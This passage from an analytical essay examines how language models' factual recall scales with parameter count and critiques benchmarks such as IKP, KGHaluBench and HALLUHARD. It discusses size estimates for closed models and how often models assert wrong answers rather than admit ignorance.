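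$$\log_{10} S_{1/2} = \frac{5.19 - 1.48\,\log_{10} P}{0.46}$$

The midpoint is a topic with about 220,000 works for a model with 70 billion parameters, and about 800 works for one with 405 billion. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten improves quality as much as multiplying the number of works by about 1,600.

That ratio probably understates the value of repetition. A topic with more works also has more papers to remember, so *S* doesn't measure how often the training text mentions any one of them. Citation counts are a closer guide to that. The median work that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version, so the larger model was recalling less famous papers.

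At the low end of the curve, models mostly fill in templates. Eight of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in its references for all 24 topics.

The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality (an R² of 0.60) across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%. Within single families, R² rises to between 0.74 and 0.94, but each of those fits uses three to six models and appears to use one average per model. Fitting one average per model across all 16 models gives an R² of 0.79, so much of the apparent improvement comes from averaging over topics.

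The evidence for the S-shape itself is modest. Smith and colleagues scored partly relevant references in several ways, and R² ranged from 0.50 to 0.61 for the S-curve and from 0.48 to 0.57 for a straight line in the same two variables. The straight line fails at the extremes, where it would predict qualities below 0 or above 1, but the two are hard to tell apart in the middle.

Smith and colleagues say their theory motivates the formula, but they don't claim to have derived it. Their argument about interference leads to a power law, in which the share of facts recalled grows as a power of *P* times a power of *S*. That product can exceed 1, so they chose a logistic function to keep the prediction between 0 and 1. The data also can't separate the assumptions behind the two powers, because the fit shows only their combined effect.

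Predictions far outside the data are therefore unreliable. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on the school dropout topic, but the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both are more than 80 times the parameter count of the largest model in the fit.

### From a score to a parameter count

On Li's IKP benchmark, each tier's S-curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of model size, and the curves rise over different ranges of size. Across the open models, whose sizes are public, these are the average gains for each tenfold increase in parameters:

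| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 7.2 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 2.2 |

As one tier levels off the next is still rising, so the overall score, which averages all seven, follows a nearly straight line, gaining 15.9 points for each tenfold increase:

$$\text{score} = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves for *N*. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%, so log₁₀ *N* is (0.826 − 0.242)/0.159, or about 3.67, which gives roughly 4,700 billion parameters.

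The line has an R² of 0.910 on 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. To test it, Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90% interval extends about 3.2-fold in either direction. The interval is wide because doubling a model's size adds less than five points to its score, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in size.

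Even that interval may be too narrow for a closed model. Li dropped open models that refused an unusual number of questions or that later training seemed to have damaged, and outsiders can't be sure whether a closed model belongs in either group. Estimates for such models can be far off. Hermes 3, a version of Llama with 405 billion parameters, scores like one with 22 billion. R² is 0.815 on a set of 100 open models that Li used to study change over time.

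Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts these models' scores better than the number used per word, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. That fits the idea that facts are spread over all the experts. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the number used per word varies little between these models, which by itself lowers R². In the first version of the study, the two counts gave much closer median errors in estimated size, at factors of 1.49 and 1.69.

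### Closed models above a trillion parameters

These are some of Li's estimates for closed models, using the higher-scoring of the versions with and without reasoning:

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
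| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.8% | 0.7 trillion | 0.2–2.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.2 trillion | 0.1–0.8 trillion |

The estimates above a trillion parameters are the weakest, because the line is fitted to very few models that large. The largest open models in the calibration are DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, with about 1 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score corresponds to 181 billion parameters without reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it, a twelvefold difference even though the stored facts are the same. Kimi K2.5 is also a landmark model, so its score on tier 5 is too high.

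The test also leaves larger models less room to improve. GPT-5.5 already gets at least 95% on each of the first five tiers, so almost all further gains would have to come from tiers 6 and 7. For the average to keep rising by 15.9 points with each tenfold increase in size, those two tiers would have to gain a combined 111 points or so each time. Among the open models, their combined gain was about 10 points per tenfold increase. Both tiers may rise faster at larger sizes, as tiers 4 and 5 did, but no open model is large enough to show how fast.

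### Whether models store facts more efficiently than before

Li also claims that newer models store no more facts per parameter than older ones. This responds to the Densing Law, a proposal that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li argues that a better training method can teach a model to reason with fewer parameters, but can't reduce the number needed to store a fact the model can't work out, such as a founding year.

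To test this, Li fitted the scores of 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to both their size and release date. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. A doubling of storage per parameter every three and a half months would have raised them by about 1.29 points a month.

Scores rose quickly on tests that depend more on reasoning. At a given model size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, which is purely factual, rose by only 0.03 points a month, although developers had published SimpleQA scores for just ten of the models.

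Sturb and LawrenceC tried hard to overturn this result in the first version of the study. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the landmark models and changed the scoring. The trend always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. They accept the finding for the IKP questions, but note that the Densing Law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts.

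The data rule out fast improvement more convincingly than slow improvement. At the slope from the same fit, 0.13 points a month is equivalent to about 28% more parameters each year. The top of the interval corresponds to about 87% more, whereas the Densing Law implies nearly eleven times as many. Li's score could also hide part of a real gain if newer models decline to answer more often, because it counts an admission of not knowing as a miss.

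### The floor in the first version

The first version of Li's study deducted one point for each wrong answer, so *w* was 1. A model that guessed badly could get a negative score on a tier. The paper stated that these negative scores were kept, but Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code had raised them to zero.

The floor raises scores most for small models that guess a lot. In a recalculation from the revised paper's figures with *w* = 1, Gemma 3 4B averages −0.31 without the floor and 0.22 with it, while GPT-5.5 averages 0.66 without it and 0.74 with it. The floor roughly halves the gap between the two models, which makes the line relating score to size much flatter. On a flatter line, each extra point of score corresponds to a larger increase in size, so the size estimates for the strongest models grow.

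When Sturb and LawrenceC removed the floor and the 131 questions they had flagged as faulty, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They warned readers not to take 1.5 trillion as the model's real size either, and treated the drop as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models.

A reader commenting on their post objected that any scoring rule is arbitrary, and that removing the floor makes the line fit the open models worse. R² did fall from 0.917 to 0.815 with the corrections. But several rules that fit the open models well give different sizes for the closed ones. In a reply under the username bojieli, Li listed ten combinations of penalty, floor and calibration set, with estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. With a penalty of 0.5, for example, the estimate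 was 8.3 trillion with the floor (R² = 0.920) and 3.1 trillion without it (R² = 0.878).

Li conceded in the reply that IKP "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" and that a range would have been more honest than a single number. The revised paper reports ranges but still ranks closed models by their central estimates.

### Scoring without a penalty

The revised paper also sets *w* to 0, which gives a wrong answer and an admission the same score of zero. No tier can then score below zero, so the floor has no effect. The table gives estimates in trillions of parameters under different penalties. The GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 columns use the floor, and the Opus 4.7 column is for the version without reasoning.

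| Penalty *w* | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5, with floor | GPT-5.5, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.54 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.76 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 0.97 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-4.1 looks four times as large as Opus 4.7, but with a penalty of 1 they look the same size. The penalty changes the comparison because GPT-4.1 answers more readily. On tier 6, GPT-4.1 got 47% right and 52% wrong, so it hardly ever declined. Opus 4.7 got 20% right and 10% wrong, and declined most of the rest.

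Li defends a penalty of zero as the simplest choice and one that nobody can adjust to get a preferred answer. That's a good reason to fix the rule in advance, but it doesn't make the size estimates more accurate. A penalty of 0.25 fits the open models slightly better, with an R² of 0.936 and a narrower interval.

Cautious models now look smaller than they did under a penalty. Without reasoning, the estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for 4.6 to 0.54 trillion for 4.7 and 0.24 trillion for 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and calls the estimates for such models lower bounds. The estimate isn't necessarily a lower bound on a cautious model's size, even though the score may well be a lower bound on what the model can recall. The line gives only the typical size for a given score, and some models score far higher than is typical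 for their size. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, has 284 billion parameters but scores like a model with 1.5 trillion.

Making every model answer, including the open models used for calibration, would remove the effect of caution. But it would also give more weight to lucky guesses, which may already distort the estimates for small models that rarely decline to answer. The estimate for SmolLM2-360M, for example, is five times its real size.

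## Comparing models by what they admit and what they assert

A fair comparison of two models' admissions starts with the same questions, prompt, settings and judge for both. The two models should also know about equally much, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions either to admit ignorance or to bluff. Li's results for IKP contain a pair that comes close. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, two small OpenAI models of different generations, score 55.4% and 55.5% overall and have almost the same share of correct answers in every tier. The table gives percentages of all replies:

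| Tier | GPT-4o mini: correct | Wrong | Declined | GPT-5 mini: correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 89 | 10 | 1 | 89 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 65 | 32 | 3 | 65 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | 25 | 48 | 27 | 25 | 2 | 73 |
| 6 | 7 | 71 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 90 |
| 7 | 5 | 60 | 35 | 4 | 6 | 90 |

The "declined" columns show what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers. This includes admissions of not knowing, some hedges and policy refusals, and the half marks not given to vague answers about researchers.

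GPT-5 mini starts declining to answer around the point where it stops answering correctly. Its attempt rate drops from 70% in tier 4 to 27% in tier 5, so its admission midpoint is between those tiers. GPT-4o mini still attempts 65% of the questions in tier 7, so its admission midpoint is beyond the end of the scale. Over tiers 5–7, the conditional wrong rate is 68% for GPT-4o mini and 4% for GPT-5 mini.

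GPT-4o mini declines to answer less often in tier 6 than in tiers 5 and 7, probably because of how the questions are worded. Questions about computer scientists invite the model to say if it doesn't know the person, and these made up half of tiers 5 and 7 but only 30% of tier 6 before Li removed the faulty questions.

Each of the harder tiers has roughly 180 questions left. The 46-point gap in wrong answers on tier 5 therefore has a 95% margin of about 8 points, so it is too large to be due to chance. The match on correct answers in that tier has a margin of about 9 points, so the two models' true rates of correct answers could still differ modestly.

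Matching on correct answers also tends to understate the cautious model's knowledge. If forced to answer, GPT-5 mini would presumably have got some of the questions it declined right, while GPT-4o mini had already guessed at most of the tier. Matching on forced-answer curves would avoid this, but it requires a run Li didn't do.

Even without that run, we can tell that GPT-5 mini wasn't declining at random. It got 93% of its tier 5 attempts right. If it had declined at random, it would have scored about 93% on the whole tier by attempting every question, which is more than the full-size GPT-4.1 scored (82%) when it attempted practically every one. GPT-5 mini may have been declining partly by type of question, since each tier mixes questions about researchers, founding years and other facts.

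A similar contrast exists among much stronger models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 each get 20% of tier 7 right, but GPT-5.5 answers another 72% wrongly and Fable 5 another 20%. Over all seven tiers, GPT-5.5's share of correct answers is 2.1 points higher than Fable 5's, and its share of wrong answers is about 9 points higher. An error penalty above roughly 0.23 would put Fable 5 ahead.

### How far the rate marks a developer

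Li calls the conditional wrong rate on tiers 5–7 a signature of the developer. Some of the published figures don't fit the paper's definition of that rate. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gets 24% of tier 7 right and 73% wrong. It almost never declines, so its rate can't be close to the published 35%. That figure and several others appear to be wrong answers as a share of all replies, which makes models that get many questions right look better. The last column below applies the stated definition to Li's results by tier.

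| Models | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Gemma models | 89–97% | 95–99% (Gemma 3, 1–27 billion parameters) |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 98–99% | 98% or more |
| GPT-5 mini and nano | 3–4% | 4–5% |
| Claude models, average | 11% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 96% |

The half marks in the "declined" share may make the recalculated rates slightly low. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is also hard to compare with the others. It is a landmark model, so nearly all its misses fall in tier 7 by construction.

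The corrected figures weaken the case for a signature, since two Google models of the same generation are now 68 points apart. OpenAI's main models vary even more from one release to the next:

| Model | Correct, tiers 5–7 | Wrong, tiers 5–7 | Conditional wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 12% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 49% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 21% | 39% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 11% | 17% |
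| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 18% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3 | 39% | 27% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 36% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 36% | 91% |

Li describes the drop in wrong assertions from GPT-4.1 to the small GPT-5 models as a generational shift in safety calibration. Among the full-size models, the shift had reversed by GPT-5.5, which asserts a wrong answer nearly as often as GPT-4.1 when it doesn't have the right one. GPT-5.5's misses are concentrated in tier 7, but the change in difficulty doesn't explain the reversal, because within that tier alone the rate of wrong assertions among misses rises from 17% for GPT-5.1 to 90% for GPT-5.5.

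Anthropic's models are the strongest evidence for Li's claim. Across 25 entries, some of them the same model with and without reasoning, no Claude model exceeds 45%. But the range is wide, starting at about 1% for Claude 3 Haiku. Claude Opus rose from 4% for Opus 4 to 36% for Opus 4.6, then fell to 9% for Opus 4.8.

These comparisons mix models that know different amounts. The next table keeps to models with overall scores between 68% and 72%, so that their correct answers are roughly matched:

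| Model | Correct, tiers 5–7 | Wrong, tiers 5–7 | Conditional wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 38% | 48% | 78% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 36% | 39% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34% | 30% | 45% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 34% | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 37% | 17% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 32% | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 11% | 17% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the same rate as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and more than twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.7. The developer's name is somewhat informative, especially for Anthropic, but I would not use it to predict how a new release behaves. The rate has to be measured for each model and each reasoning setting.

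### The same models on KGHaluBench

A second benchmark can show whether these rates come from the models or from IKP's questions. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on ten sets of 150 questions each. Its software picks a random subject from Wikidata and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children.

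A small language model first picks out the replies that decline or admit not recognising the subject. The software then compares the other replies with the subject's Wikipedia description. If the two texts are similar enough, the reply counts as "aligned", and the three facts are checked one by one. Otherwise the whole reply counts as a hallucination. This sorting agreed with human judgement 79% of the time, and the check of individual facts agreed 88% of the time.

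Two small models had exactly the same share of aligned replies:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 38.80% | 38.80% |
| Declined | 31.20% | 2.53% |
| Hallucinated | 30.00% | 58.67% |
| Conditional wrong rate | 49% | 96% |

Robertson and colleagues take the equal alignment to mean equal breadth of knowledge. Alignment only shows that a reply resembles the right description, and they never required the models to answer. But the fact check also supports their interpretation. Among the aligned replies, Llama and Gemma each got 52% of the facts wrong or left them out.

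The benchmark's headline accuracy score gives a reply one point for each of the three facts and one point for declining. Llama scores 28.9% and Gemma 19.5%, but without the points for declining, both would score between 18% and 19%. The published hallucination rate, 44% for Llama and 60% for Gemma, leaves admissions out of the denominator, which hides much of the difference in how often the models assert wrong answers.

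The published shares make it possible to calculate a conditional wrong rate for every model on this benchmark and compare it with IKP:

| Model | KGHaluBench | IKP, tiers 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94% | 21% |
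| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28% | 87% |

The first six models are all closed, and their rates on the two tests agree well given how different the questions and judges are. The fall from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mini is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of IKP. For the four open models at the bottom, the rates on the two tests don't agree at all, with some higher on IKP and others higher on the other test.

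The wording of the prompts is a likely reason that the two Llamas and Qwen decline less often on KGHaluBench than on IKP. KGHaluBench's prompt calls for a 200-word overview that "must include" certain details, which encourages a model to write something, whereas many of IKP's hard questions invite it to say that it doesn't know. The wording can't explain why gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, declines far more often on KGHaluBench. Differences in difficulty, reasoning settings or the hosting service could also contribute. For these models, a rate from a single benchmark describes behavior on one prompt and one set of questions, so it can't be treated as a trait of the model.

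### Counting only the claims a model makes

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested models in longer conversations. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another language model ask follow-ups. The tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge extracted the claims and looked up the cited sources, reading the full text where necessary. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming questions, the judge assessed each reply as a whole instead.

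About 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed this test with web search on, and about 60% with it off. Errors became more common in later turns because models built on their earlier mistakes.

These percentages are calculated only over claims that the model made, so they leave out admissions of ignorance and aren't conditional wrong rates. A model that answers ten questions and makes up three answers has the same 30% rate as one that answers two hundred and makes up sixty. The measure is closest to the complement of accuracy when attempted, C, and shows little about where the attempt curve falls. It is also stricter than a check of the facts alone, because a true claim with an invented citation fails.

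The judge's decisions on whether a source supports a claim matched the consensus of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The annotators checked a little over 120 claims from ten replies about research papers, so agreement could differ in law and medicine.

Fan and colleagues found that switching on reasoning reduced hallucinations, but that more reasoning effort did not always reduce them further. On Li's questions, reasoning moves the conditional wrong rate in either direction:

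| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 78% |

Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's attempt rate on tiers 5–7 by 47 percentage points. Correct answers rose by 16 points and wrong ones by 31, so only about a third of the extra attempts were right. Reporting accuracy alone would make this look like a large improvement.

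### What training changes

Later training can change a model's attempt curve a lot while leaving its knowledge about the same. DeepSeek made one of the models in Li's study by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the output of its reasoning model, R1. The original scores 56.8% on IKP and the retrained version scores 57.2%. On tiers 5–7, the share of correct answers rose only from 15% to 18%, but the share of wrong answers rose from 14% to 44% and the conditional wrong rate from 16% to 53%.

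The retrained model also reasons before it answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The result is consistent with a warning that Fan and colleagues cite from Song and colleagues (2025), who found that training with rewards can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

Outsiders usually don't know which closed-model releases share their original training, so Li looked for evidence in the models' wrong answers. Two models that both get an obscure question wrong seldom give the same wrong answer by coincidence. On tiers 5 and 6, the share of identical wrong answers averages 2% between models from different developers. It is 56% between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which suggests that they are the same underlying model.

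GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer on seven of the 22 questions that both got wrong, or 32%. With so few questions, the 95% interval is about 16% to 53%, but even 16% is far above the rate for unrelated models. Li takes this as a sign of shared ancestry, though overlapping training data could have a similar effect. If Li is right, OpenAI raised the conditional wrong rate from 17% to 98% by changing the training of a related model. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 shared no wrong answers on 22 questions, so the fall in that rate between them may come from a new training run.

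This method works poorly on cautious models, because it needs questions on which both models assert something false. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini share only seven such questions, since GPT-5 mini rarely gives a wrong answer.

If training rewards the net score with an error penalty of 1, easy questions alone should teach a model almost nothing about admitting ignorance, however many there are. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time earns 0.9 points on average by answering it and 0 by declining.

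Training only on questions that the model always gets wrong has the opposite drawback. Declining is always the best response, so the model can learn to decline anything that looks obscure, whether or not it knows the answer. Mixing known and unknown facts of similar obscurity, asked in the same wording, would reward it for telling the two apart. In signal detection terms, the mixture could train sensitivity, while the always-wrong questions alone could simply make the criterion for answering stricter.

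### More knowledge or more admissions

A model can give fewer wrong answers by answering more questions correctly or by admitting ignorance more often. The conditional wrong rate helps to separate the two, because the share of wrong answers is that rate multiplied by the share of questions the model doesn't answer correctly.

From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, wrong answers on tiers 5–7 fell from 60% to 4% with no gain in correct answers, so the whole reduction came from declining to answer more often. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5, wrong answers fell from 49% to 36%. Greater knowledge accounts for roughly three-quarters of that reduction, because the rise in correct answers would have brought wrong answers down to about 39% even if the conditional wrong rate had stayed at 98%.

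GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 are a good pair for comparing knowledge because both attempt nearly every question. GPT-5.5's share of correct answers is 13 points higher on tier 5, 20 points higher on tier 6 and no higher on tier 7. Since GPT-4.1 already attempted nearly every question, the gains on tiers 5 and 6 can't come from a drop in caution.

The same calculation fails when the earlier model is cautious. On tier 5, GPT-5.5 got 95% right and GPT-5.1 got 66%, but GPT-5.1 declined about 30% of the questions and answered 4% wrongly. It might have known nearly all of the answers to the questions it declined. The gap on tier 6, 67% against 27%, could also come from caution, since GPT-5.1 declined 59% of those questions. Without a run in which the models have to answer every question, the results can't show that GPT-5.5 knows more than GPT-5.1.

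On tiers 5–7, GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than GPT-5 (61% versus 47%) but also more wrong ones (36% versus 21%). Fan and colleagues cite a related result from Ravichander and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models made fewer errors than small ones when a question called for an answer, but not necessarily when it called for a refusal.

Models that know more also make different kinds of errors. Robertson and colleagues compared models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger closed models, and found that replies about the wrong thing fell from 55% of attempts in the smaller models to 12% in the larger ones. In the remaining replies, the share of facts that were wrong or missing fell less steeply, from 52% to about 27%. About 40% of the larger models' replies had exactly one faulty fact.

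A strong model may recognise a museum and describe it correctly but still give the wrong founding year. The reader needs the model to say that it isn't sure of the year, since claiming never to have heard of the museum would be false. KGHaluBench gives no credit for that admission, because it marks both omitted and invented facts as incorrect.
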